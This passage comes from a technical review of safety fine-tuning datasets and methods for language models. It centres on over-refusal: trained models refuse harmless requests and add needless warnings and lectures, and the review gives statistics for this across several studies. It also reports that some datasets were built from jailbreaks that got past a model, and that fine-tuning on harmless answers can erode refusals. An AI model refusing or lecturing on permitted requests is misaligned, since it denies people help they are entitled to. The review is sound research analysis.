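The model trained with 2,000 safety examples also over-refused, giving exaggeratedly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. The researchers tried no larger amount, so the study does not show where the harm from extra data begins or ends. They suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that look dangerous. One of their published training pairs suggests another cause. The instruction is to compose a list of the worst insults, and the target reply says that the assistant avoids insulting language. Under the many policies that would permit such a list, this reply is itself an over-refusal.

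### A thousand better replies

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) focused on the replies in *STAR-1*, a dataset for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They then prompted DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with each request and a written policy, and it wrote reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored each result from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether it applied only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of its reasoning.

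Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To reach 1,000 without losing variety, the team multiplied the share of the dataset from each example's source by the share in its category of harm, and repeatedly removed the example with the highest product.

The researchers trained five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the resulting data. Averaged over four safety tests, the share of safe replies rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for the smallest model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Scores on mathematics, coding and science fell by about one percentage point on average.

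Switching to STAR-1 improved safety more than adding examples from SafeChain, an older dataset of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe replies 67.1% of the time when trained on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, 70.6% when trained on all 40,000, and 93.3% when trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples. The two datasets differ in their requests, policies and filtering, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. In a narrower test, training on 1,000 examples from STAR-1's own pool that GPT-4o had scored lower gave 83.9%. The strict filter therefore seems to account for about nine of the 26 points between STAR-1 and the 1,000-example SafeChain sample.

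The replies also have to suit the model. When the team removed the reasoning from the targets, the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. Chat models, which do not normally reason before answering, did slightly better without the reasoning.

Two of the models trained on STAR-1 over-refused, answering on average only 68.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Adding as many as 915 harmless variants of the training requests raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

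### What ten times more refusals buy

SafeChain and STAR-1 differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They compare their new 2,400-example dataset, Less is Safer, with three much larger datasets, each used both in full and as a random sample of 2,400 examples. For each model, all training runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same settings.

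*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces two of the three large datasets, TRIDENT-Core and TRIDENT-Edge. The third is WildJailbreak. The table shows what the target replies contain in these and the older datasets, because this matters for interpreting the results.

| Dataset | Examples | What the target replies contain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | Up to 2,000 | Mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5-turbo |
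| STAR-1 | 1,000 | Reasoning about a written policy, then an answer that follows it, written by DeepSeek-R1 |
| TRIDENT-Core and TRIDENT-Edge | 26,311 and 18,773 | Replies by GPT-4o-mini that name the harm, cite ethical or legal principles and offer constructive guidance |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | Replies to harmful and harmless requests; those to harmful ones often open with "I'm sorry, but I can't" |
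| Less is Safer | 2,400 | Half are TRIDENT replies; half, by Gemini 3.0 Flash, answer the harmless part of a request and decline or warn about the rest |

None of these methods uses a forbidden reply as a training target, but at least one still generates forbidden replies while building its dataset. To build TRIDENT-Edge, Wu and colleagues rewrote requests as jailbreaks and kept only those that got past the defences of Llama 3.1 8B. This test relied on the model complying with the jailbreaks, although they then paired each request they kept with a new, safe reply.

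The weakest version also depends on someone's judgement of what is safe. In one Less is Safer example, the user wants make-up to hide marks on their wrists from people who might see the marks as a safety risk, and says a broken bracelet caused them. The target gives the make-up advice and adds a crisis line. In an earlier round, the model that judged candidate requests had rejected a similar request from a user who claimed to be preparing for a film role. The assistant cannot check either story, and a stricter reviewer might well count the accepted reply as boundary-crossing.

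The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after general instruction training with no safety data, and for the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. The unsafe-response rate is an average over six sets of harmful requests, three of them made up of jailbreaks, and the over-refusal rate is an average over five sets of harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
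|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

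The TRIDENT rows show the effect of data quantity most directly, because those datasets contain only harmful requests. Eight to eleven times more data lowered the unsafe-response rate by between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Over-refusal rose by two to five points in three of the four comparisons and fell by three in the other. With one result per dataset, the smaller differences could easily be noise.

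The largest gain was for Qwen, where the full TRIDENT-Edge set cut the unsafe-response rate almost in half. Most of the improvement came on jailbreaks. The rate fell from 13.4% to 8.8% on one jailbreak test and from 6.8% to 2.3% on another. A developer who worries mainly about determined attackers might accept more over-refusal in exchange for fewer successful jailbreaks.

WildJailbreak differs because it also includes harmless requests. Using about 110 times more of it improved both the unsafe-response rate and the over-refusal rate for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced over-refusal by about five points but did not change the unsafe-response rate.

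Li, Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data in smaller steps, from 600 to 1,800 examples. On held-out requests from TRIDENT-Edge, the unsafe-response rate fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, and then only to 0.70% with 1,800. So adding more refusals helps much less after about the first thousand, at least on requests similar to those in training.

The main claim, that Less is Safer beats all the larger datasets overall, depends on how one weighs over-refusal against unsafe replies. The overall score is the harmonic mean of 100% minus each average error rate, which treats the two errors as about equally bad. By that measure Less is Safer beats them on both models, but its unsafe-response rate is more than twice that of the full TRIDENT-Edge set on Llama and about three and a half times as high on Qwen. This trade-off looks excellent for harmless questions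 about weeds or balloons but poor for questions about nerve agents.

The tests may also somewhat favour the Less is Safer dataset. On Llama, its biggest advantage in reducing over-refusal is on FalseReject, a benchmark whose method of writing prompts inspired the dataset's own. On XSTest, which people wrote by hand, Llama refused 34.8% of harmless requests after training on Less is Safer, compared with 6.4% after training on all of WildJailbreak.

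### How Less is Safer picks its requests

If about a thousand refusals are nearly enough, it makes sense to choose them well. Li, Yu and colleagues choose them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. In this autoencoder, one feature responds to biological weapons and another to punctuation.

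The selection has three steps:

1. The researchers run each request through Llama 3.1 8B and take the hidden state at layer 24 for every token. The autoencoder turns each hidden state into activations of 131,072 features. For each request, they keep the highest activation that each feature reaches on any token.
2. For each feature j, they calculate pⱼ, the share of requests that activate it, once for TRIDENT-Edge and once for a general instruction dataset. The feature's score is log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) for the harmful requests minus the same quantity for the general ones, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. A score above zero marks the feature as safety-related, and 54,390 features pass.
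3. They pick requests one at a time. At each step they take the request that adds the most safety-related features not yet covered, divided by its number of words, and they stop at 1,200.

Using log-odds helps avoid overlooking features for rare dangers. Suppose a feature for biological weapons is active in 1% of harmful requests and 0.01% of general ones. The difference is less than one percentage point, but the odds are about 100 times higher for harmful requests, so the feature gets a high score.

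Dividing by length keeps long requests from ranking high merely because they activate more of everything. Of 18,773 requests, a 17-word one about corporate fraud and legal loopholes ranked eighth, while a 212-word one that kept returning to a single theme, justifying violent protest, ranked last.

The other 1,200 examples start from harmless requests that the same procedure selects from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to wrongly refuse. A model rewrites each request until a safety classifier flags it but a judge still rates it harmless.

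To test the selection method, the team used five strategies to choose 1,200 requests from TRIDENT-Core and compared the resulting models. The average unsafe-response rate over the six test sets was 8.9% with the method above and 13.1% with random selection. However, the model trained on a set chosen to cover as few features as possible had a rate of 13.2%, about the same as random, which is surprising if coverage matters.

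A second ablation tests what each half of the dataset contributes. All four training sets in this table have 2,400 examples, and the model is Llama.

| Training data | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only, random from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful requests only, selected by features | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
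| Half and half (Less is Safer) | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Training on harmful requests alone made the model safe, but it then refused more than half of the harmless requests. A model trained only on harmless requests complied with more than a quarter of the harmful ones. Training on a mixture of the two kept most of the benefit of each.

Most of the improvement from this dataset seems to come from its harmless half, although Li, Yu and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to the feature-based selection. With 2,400 harmful requests, feature-based selection was 0.2 points better than random selection on safety and more than four points worse on over-refusal. The selection method may matter when a developer can include only about a thousand refusals.

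That half also changes how the model phrases its replies. About 65% of its target replies end with a sentence expressing hope that the answer helps, and the trained model ended 20% of its safe replies to one set of jailbreaks the same way. Models trained only on the harmful half never used this ending. The model also picks up the caution in the target replies. When asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game, it gave game advice but then warned that such a game can be problematic and declined to explain how to destroy a real city. The benchmark counted this as a normal answer, so the over-refusal rates probably miss a lot of needless lecturing.

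### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Xue and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In their example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is wrong, but the model is trained to refuse after the whole request, including "Can you help me" and "create a video", and nothing in the loss ties the refusal to the deception alone. They call the harmless cues that become linked to refusal "refusal triggers".

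Their loss has the same two parts as before, with a weight α on the refusals and 1 − α on the harmless examples. The second part could correct the mistake only if the harmless examples contain the same cues, and general instructions about recipes and grammar mostly do not.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally and securely. They kept a cleaned request only if GPT-4o answered it. They then reworded each one three times, with each version further from the original.

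Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them and 96.4% of the most distant rewordings. That result is weak evidence about triggers, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse nearly anything. The version trained with α = 0.2 is more informative. It refused 71.4% of the cleaned requests and 45.4% of the most distant rewordings, so refusals became less common as the wording got further from the training data.

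The researchers also found that, in the hidden states of a Llama 2 model, ordinary test requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation.

The remedy is to pair the cleaned requests with helpful answers and use them as the harmless training examples. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The results below are for the Llama 3 model. The first four rows give the share of harmless requests the model refused, and the last two give the share of harmful requests it complied with.

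| Test | Before safety training | Refusals plus 22,000 general examples | Refusals plus 248 cleaned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard harmless requests (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
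| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The model trained on the 248 examples handled harmless requests far better but was modestly less safe. The paper says this training brought refusals below their level before safety training, but its results for this method show refusals above that level on nearly every test. The model still refused more than half of the hardest harmless requests.

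The comparison may also overstate how well the remedy works. The competing model refused 96% of school mathematics problems even after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, which is a severe failure. Bianchi and colleagues mixed 2,000 refusals into roughly 20,000 Alpaca examples and saw no loss of general ability, so a better-tuned mixture would probably have been a stronger competitor. The refusal counts also rely on keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot", which miss polite evasions.

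Another experiment avoids the first of these problems by comparing cleaned requests only with their own rewordings. When Xue and colleagues trained on the more distant rewordings, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then to 60.3%, while compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. This is the paper's best evidence that harmless examples work by resembling the harmful ones.

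The wording of the target replies can also contribute to models refusing harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, held 256 harmful requests fixed and changed only the replies. One version gave a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and another gave only the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the reply raised the figure from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim conclude that repeating a standard phrase across many different requests encourages the model to connect refusal with superficial cues.

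The model also answered more of the harmless questions when the explanations named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, than when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" (80% versus 66%). Neither version included a stock refusal.

Leaving out the refusal raised compliance with one set of malicious instructions from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B, although average results on four tests that included jailbreaks barely changed. Better explanations alone are unlikely to stop models from refusing harmless requests. TRIDENT's replies already name the harm and the principle at stake, and the Llama models trained on them still refused about half of the harmless requests.

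## Near-miss requests on both sides of the line

Harmless training requests prevent over-refusal best when they contain the same refusal triggers as the harmful ones. Refusal triggers are innocent wording that a model learns to associate with refusing. A developer can go further by writing harmful and harmless requests in matched pairs that differ in little except the feature that determines whether the model should refuse, an idea about fifty years older than today's chatbots.

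### Winston's arch

Patrick Winston developed the idea of a near miss in his 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which describes a program that learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) reports that he defined a near miss as something that closely resembles the concept being taught and differs from it in only a few important ways.

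In *Lecture 15*, a class he taught at MIT in 2010, Winston explained the method with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The program first stores a description of one arch, including that the uprights support the top. The teacher then shows a similar arrangement in which the uprights no longer support anything, and tells the program that this is not an arch. Only the support relations have changed, so the program replaces "support" with "must support". Next the teacher pushes the uprights together under the top block and says that this isn't an arch either, so the program adds that the uprights "must not touch". Near misses like these always narrow the concept, and positive examples always widen it. For example, an arch with a red top teaches the program that the top doesn't have to be white.

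A negative example that differs from a positive one in many ways teaches far less than a near miss. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) gives a tower of cubes as a "far miss" for an arch. A learner told that the tower is not an arch cannot tell which of the differences is responsible.

The method depends heavily on the teacher. In *Vision and Description*, a 1971 account of the program, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could send it "irreparably off the track". Winston's teacher also worked in a tiny world of blocks and could change one relation without changing the others, which is rarely possible with requests in English.

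In Winston's scheme, a near miss lies just outside the concept. If the concept is "permitted reply", the near miss is a forbidden reply that is almost acceptable, and some forms of preference training use such replies as negative examples. To avoid writing them, a developer can put the near miss in the request instead. The developer pairs two requests on the same topic, only one of which asks for something the policy forbids, and the model is trained to refuse that one and answer the other. Both target replies are permitted text, and the model still gets a contrast that points to the feature that decides whether a request is allowed.

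### Writing near-misses by the thousand

Winston's teacher built each scene deliberately, but developers now need thousands of near-misses and have language models write them. For OR-Bench, Mixtral 8x7B wrote harmless requests around toxic words, and several other models checked the results. *FalseReject* (2025) used adversarial interaction between several models to produce 16,000 harmless requests that look toxic, in 44 categories. Fine-tuning on them substantially reduced needless refusals in models that do not reason before answering.

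A harmless request can easily be too far from the line to be useful. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse a request with an openly protective purpose, such as one for security measures to prevent an attack. The harmless requests in its 200 synthetic pairs therefore use ambiguous, educational or narrative wording, and models refuse about 18% to 20% of them. The generator's instructions in *SSP-Bench* (2026) similarly discourage explanations such as "for my thesis", on the grounds that real users are more direct. Such phrases are also a risk in training data, because if every harmless request states an innocent purpose, the model may learn to answer anyone who states one.

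Automatic checking has a weakness too, because a checker that is itself oversensitive to certain words will discard the harmless requests that use them, and those are the most useful ones for training the model.

### A boundary inside one topic

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested near-miss requests under a policy that forbids political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but permits factual questions about the same politics. This policy might suit a civics tutor, though another company could reasonably permit persuasive essays. Ideally, a model would refuse all forbidden requests and no others, but training on refusals can also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

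The team started with the harmful requests. Their pipeline divided politics into subtopics, listed several intentions for each subtopic, and wrote requests for each intention in the voice of one of 38 personas, ranging from moderates to radicals. It also set a target length for each request, because requests generated without one were too often short. After removing near-duplicates, the team had just over 40,000 harmful requests.

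The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, wrote its own refusals. The researchers gave it each request with an instruction to refuse, and kept only the replies that WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and replies, labeled as refusals. Training a model on its own replies should change its other behavior less than training it on another model's.

With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests, or 19.88% of the pool, ended up without a usable refusal. A pipeline that simply drops these loses a fifth of its data, and probably the fifth that the model finds hardest to refuse. The researchers tried two repairs:

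- **Escalate** tries the request again, up to four tiers in all, with progressively stronger instructions to refuse. It left only 79 requests, or 0.20%, without a refusal.
- **Graft** takes a refusal that mentions no particular topic from another request and attaches it to the failed one.

Both repairs fill the gap in the dataset, but López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either produces a better model. Grafting may even make the model refuse more harmless requests. In one comparison, the model refused 25.2% of the harmless XSTest requests when the researchers grafted refusals onto the failures, and 15.2% when they dropped the failures. Two runs of the same recipe could differ by as much as eight points on this test, so the difference is suggestive at best. It does fit Kim and Kim's finding that stock refusals encourage a model to refuse on superficial cues.

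When a model fails to refuse a request for propaganda, some of what it writes is presumably propaganda. The pipeline never uses that text as a training target, but the model has still generated forbidden content.

To make the pairs, a generator turned each harmful request into two new ones about the same event or institution. One asks for persuasion, propaganda, incitement or something else in H, and the other asks for facts, history or an explanation. The target was a clear violation 40% of the time, a borderline one 40% and a mixed case 20%. In one published pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

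### Different losses for the two sides

For a harmful request, the loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the refusal more likely. For a harmless request, the loss compares the model, π_θ, with π₀, a frozen copy from before safety training:

Σₜ Σₖ π₀(k | x, y₍<ₜ₎) log [ π₀(k | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_θ(k | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ],

where y is the reply and k runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity, the forward KL divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It grows when the trained model gives a low probability to tokens that the original considered likely.

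Suppose that, given a factual question, the original model has a 0.9 probability of starting an answer with "The" and a 0.1 probability of starting a refusal with "I". If refusal training has moved both probabilities to 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms. Reducing this loss moves the probabilities back towards 0.9 and 0.1.

The harmless examples therefore preserve the answers the model would have given before refusal training, rather than teaching it to answer anything new.

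### Refusals alone, and with harmless requests added

After four passes over the refusals repaired with Escalate, with no harmless examples in training, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of the harmful political requests, up from 9.47%. The training data covered only politics, but the model's average unsafe-response rate on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, it refused 74% of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, up from 2%. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the safety gain from the over-refusal.

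The next table shows the results of adding harmless data. Each figure is the average of two runs after 12 passes. The middle columns show held-out pairs.

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Unsafe-response rate, general tests | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only (Escalate) | 95.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals, general harmless requests | 89.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
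| Single-attempt refusals, general harmless requests, harmless halves of pairs | 87.4% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

The general harmless requests come from SafeChain. Qwen3-8B wrote the replies to them for the middle row, while the last row uses SafeChain's replies, so the XSTest figures in those two rows can't be compared fairly.

Most of the general safety gain disappears once the model stops refusing indiscriminately, leaving an unsafe-response rate of 19% or 20%, compared with 26% originally. ThinkSafe, an earlier recipe for the same base model, trained on many kinds of harmful requests and reported an average unsafe-response rate of about 5.6% on the same three benchmarks, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. A developer who wants general safety evidently has to train on more than one topic.

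The team also made 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-looking words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. These lowered over-refusal on XSTest, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of their effect on safety. According to the text, they lowered the unsafe-response rate relative to refusals alone. According to a figure caption, they raised harmful compliance from near zero. The caption is more plausible because the rate was already near zero with refusals alone.

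### What the pairs bought, in counts

The main test of the pairs added only their 4,986 harmless requests to the training data, which already contained the harmful requests the generator had derived the pairs from. On held-out sets of 1,539 harmless and 1,539 harmful requests, over-refusal fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and correct refusal fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

The test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, unlike real traffic. The table shows the rates as counts, first for the test and then for 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

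| | Without pairs | With pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: harmless requests refused | 507 | 64 | −443 |
| Test: harmful requests not refused | 125 | 189 | +64 |
| 10,000 requests: harmless requests refused | 3,261 | 412 | −2,849 |
| 10,000 requests: harmful requests not refused | 8 | 12 | +4 |

On the test, the pairs prevented about seven needless refusals for each extra failure to refuse. In the traffic with 1% harmful requests, they prevented about 685 per extra failure. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a failure is. Few people would object to that trade if the failure were a partisan essay, but it would be harder to accept if the failure were a working recipe for a weapon.

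Even with the pairs, about 82% of the refusals in this traffic would be mistakes, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Without the pairs, the figure would be about 97%.

The calculation treats every harmless request as a near-miss, but most real requests are not close to a boundary. If one harmless request in 20 were a near-miss and the model answered all the others, the pairs would prevent about 142 needless refusals per 10,000 requests, or 34 for each extra failure to refuse. A failure to refuse also does not always produce boundary-crossing output, since the model might answer a request for propaganda with a balanced summary.

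The benefit looks real, since it appeared again in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where refusals of harmless halves fell from 82.0% to 28.7%. Refusals of harmful halves also fell, from 85.3% to 81.0%. That decline is less certain because two runs of one recipe differed by up to 3.1 points on this measure, but it occurred in both models.

What the models learned is less clear. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command to argue for something. A model could do well by answering questions and refusing commands, without understanding manipulation. The test wouldn't reveal this, because the same generator wrote the training and test pairs. Winston's teacher avoided this kind of ambiguity by changing one relation at a time. A harder test would include commands to write neutral summaries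 and questions that ask for propaganda.

### Separating look-alikes before refusal training

Near-misses can also help before training on replies begins. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, by researchers at Huawei, adds a stage called contrastive refinement before ordinary refusal training. This stage uses only requests, sorted into harmful ones and harmless look-alikes.

The method starts from an account of why refusals spread. When a model trains on request x with reply y, the probability of y also changes for another request x′, roughly in proportion to

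K(x′, x) = ∇_θ z(x′) ∇_θ z(x)ᵀ,

where z is the model's vector of scores for the next token and ∇_θ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. If the same parameters drive the scores for both requests, K is large, and a refusal that the model learns for one carries over to the other. The Huawei team found that K was high between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and that it stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal training by itself did not teach the model to tell them apart.

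Contrastive refinement adjusts the hidden states at a middle layer, pulling together those of requests from the same group and pushing apart those from different groups, with the strongest push on the most similar pairs. The later layers stay frozen. The team proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the similarity of the hidden states sets an upper limit on K. Lowering that limit doesn't guarantee that K falls, but K had fallen substantially when they measured it on samples of 25 requests of each type.

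For this stage they used 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest. They then trained on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. The table compares this with the same refusal training alone and with a version that adds the XSTest look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. "Answered" is the average share of harmless requests answered on four tests, leaving out XSTest because the method uses it in training. "Safe" is the share of safe replies to harmful requests.

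| Model | Refusal training alone: answered / safe | Look-alikes added to fine-tuning: answered / safe | Contrastive refinement first: answered / safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% / 72% | 78% / 77% | 88% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% / 95% | 78% / 95% | 88% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% / 93% | 82% / 91% | 92% / 91% |

With contrastive refinement, the share of harmless requests answered rose by 10 to 16 points, and safety fell by at most two points. The middle column is a weak comparison, though, because harmless requests that look harmful made up little more than 1% of its fine-tuning data (250 examples), whereas they make up half of the Less is Safer dataset. Contrastive refinement also had side effects. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model rated its replies above those of the ordinary refusal-trained model in only 46% of comparisons.

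This stage is attractive to a developer who wants to avoid forbidden text, because the model learns from harmful requests and a label, and nobody has to write or sample replies to the requests.

### When harmless answers weaken refusals

Training a model to answer more harmless requests can also make it answer harmful ones, and inspecting the training data would not reveal this problem. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with models that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned them on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Afterwards, the models also complied with many harmful requests.

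The explanation is that training on harmful answers and training on these harmless ones demand the same change, from refusing to answering. If the model learns that change as a general habit, it applies it to harmful requests it never saw in training. Wang and colleagues found that two conditions have to hold together:

- The gap between what the model does at first and what the target does must be large. In practice, the model must start out refusing many of the training requests.
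- The model must have no shortcut, meaning a surface feature of the training requests that lets it fit the answers without changing how it refuses elsewhere.

They separated the two in a controlled experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted words that tend to trigger refusal into harmless requests, left the answers unchanged, and varied only how many words they inserted and where. The last column gives the share of 520 harmful requests that the model replied to without a refusal phrase. This share was about 1% before fine-tuning.

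| Inserted words | Training requests refused at first | Harmful requests not refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four, together at the end | 94% | 5% |
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Two, at random positions | 43% | 32% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |

The first and last rows use the same words and answers, and their initial refusal rates are almost equal. The model could learn to ignore the words when they always came at the end, but it couldn't when they were scattered, and it then refused far fewer harmful requests.

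Each figure comes from a single run, and a reply without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. The effect of the team's full dataset looked more moderate when a judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.01 to 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers. That damage is still serious, and a content filter had flagged nothing in the dataset. The damaged model refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 3.0%, so the damage would be hard to notice in everyday use.

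Safe-side data can therefore remove a boundary as well as teach one, so a developer can't establish that training is safe just by checking that every target reply is permitted.

### Why the loss was small in one study and large in the other

In the political experiment, adding the harmless halves lowered correct refusal by only four points, most likely because of the starting point. López-Ávila and colleagues began with a model that refused only 2% of XSTest, and their loss for harmless requests trained it to keep its original behavior. For some of the harmless data, they also removed every request that the original model had not answered, which was just 63 of the 12,018 requests with dangerous-looking words. The model's original behavior was already almost the same as the target, so the large gap that is one of the two conditions was missing.

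A gap does open during training, as the refusals push the model towards refusing harmless requests and the harmless examples push it back. But the refusals remain in the data, and the single-attempt set had 32,405 of them against 4,986 harmless halves, so a model that learned to answer everything would do badly on most of its training examples. Wang and colleagues' data had no refusals of harmful requests to prevent this.

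The difference between questions and commands may have helped as well. If the model learned only to answer political questions, that shortcut would have protected its refusals of commands to write propaganda. This flaw makes the pair result harder to interpret, but it could also partly explain why the training weakened refusals so little.

Mixing in ordinary harmless data is not a dependable substitute for refusals. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on 1,000 problem examples, it failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 15% when they replaced half of those examples with ordinary ones, but it was 96% when they kept all 1,000 and added 2,000 dialogue summaries. The number of problem examples may matter more than their share, or the kind of ordinary data may matter.

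Neither team ran the experiment that would settle the question. It would start with an assistant that already over-refuses, train it to answer the harmless requests it refuses, and vary how many refusals of matched harmful requests are included in the training data. Until someone runs it, a company takes a risk if it follows the familiar approach of collecting the harmless requests that users complained its finished assistant refused, and fine-tuning only on good answers to those requests.

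## Critiques, revisions and warnings

A developer who has collected harmful requests still needs a safe reply to each one. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can write these replies by correcting its own bad ones, guided by a list of written principles that the paper calls a "constitution". The method produces a dataset of safe replies, but it generates a great deal of forbidden text in the process.

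### From harmful draft to safe target

The researchers start with a model trained only to be helpful, which goes along with most requests. They give it a harmful request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it drafts a reply. In the paper's example, the draft recommends a made-up app for doing this. The researchers then tell the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes in its critique that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. Next they tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it writes a revision advising against the hacking. Finally, they remove the draft, the critique and the instructions, and place the revision directly after the original request.

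Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, most of them written by a model. They made four revisions for each prompt, about 731,000 in total, and drew one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

The helpful-only model wrote a draft for every prompt, although no draft is a training target or needs to stay in the dataset. The targets exclude forbidden text only if the revisions remove it. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness", so some first revisions must have kept some harmful content, and the model trained on those too.

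Crowdworkers who compared the models judged the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only one but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. Anthropic used the resulting model as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking for a revision straight after the draft. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. The team kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

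This result is less surprising given that the final model never trains on the critiques. They only help produce the target, and a large model could evidently repair a draft without them. A capable model may not need the draft either, since it can often write a good reply on the first attempt if given the policy beforehand. Reflection produced its candidate replies this way.

### What to do with the draft

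A developer who has a draft and a correction can delete the draft, as Anthropic did. The model then learns to give the safe reply from the start, but not what to do if it has already begun a harmful one.

Another option is to leave the draft in the text and exclude it from the loss. The model reads the draft but learns to write only what comes after it, so it can learn to recover.

The developer can also train on the whole text, including the draft, with a warning that the draft is bad. This makes the forbidden text a training target, so the method works only if the model learns to heed the warning.

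### Warnings inside the training text

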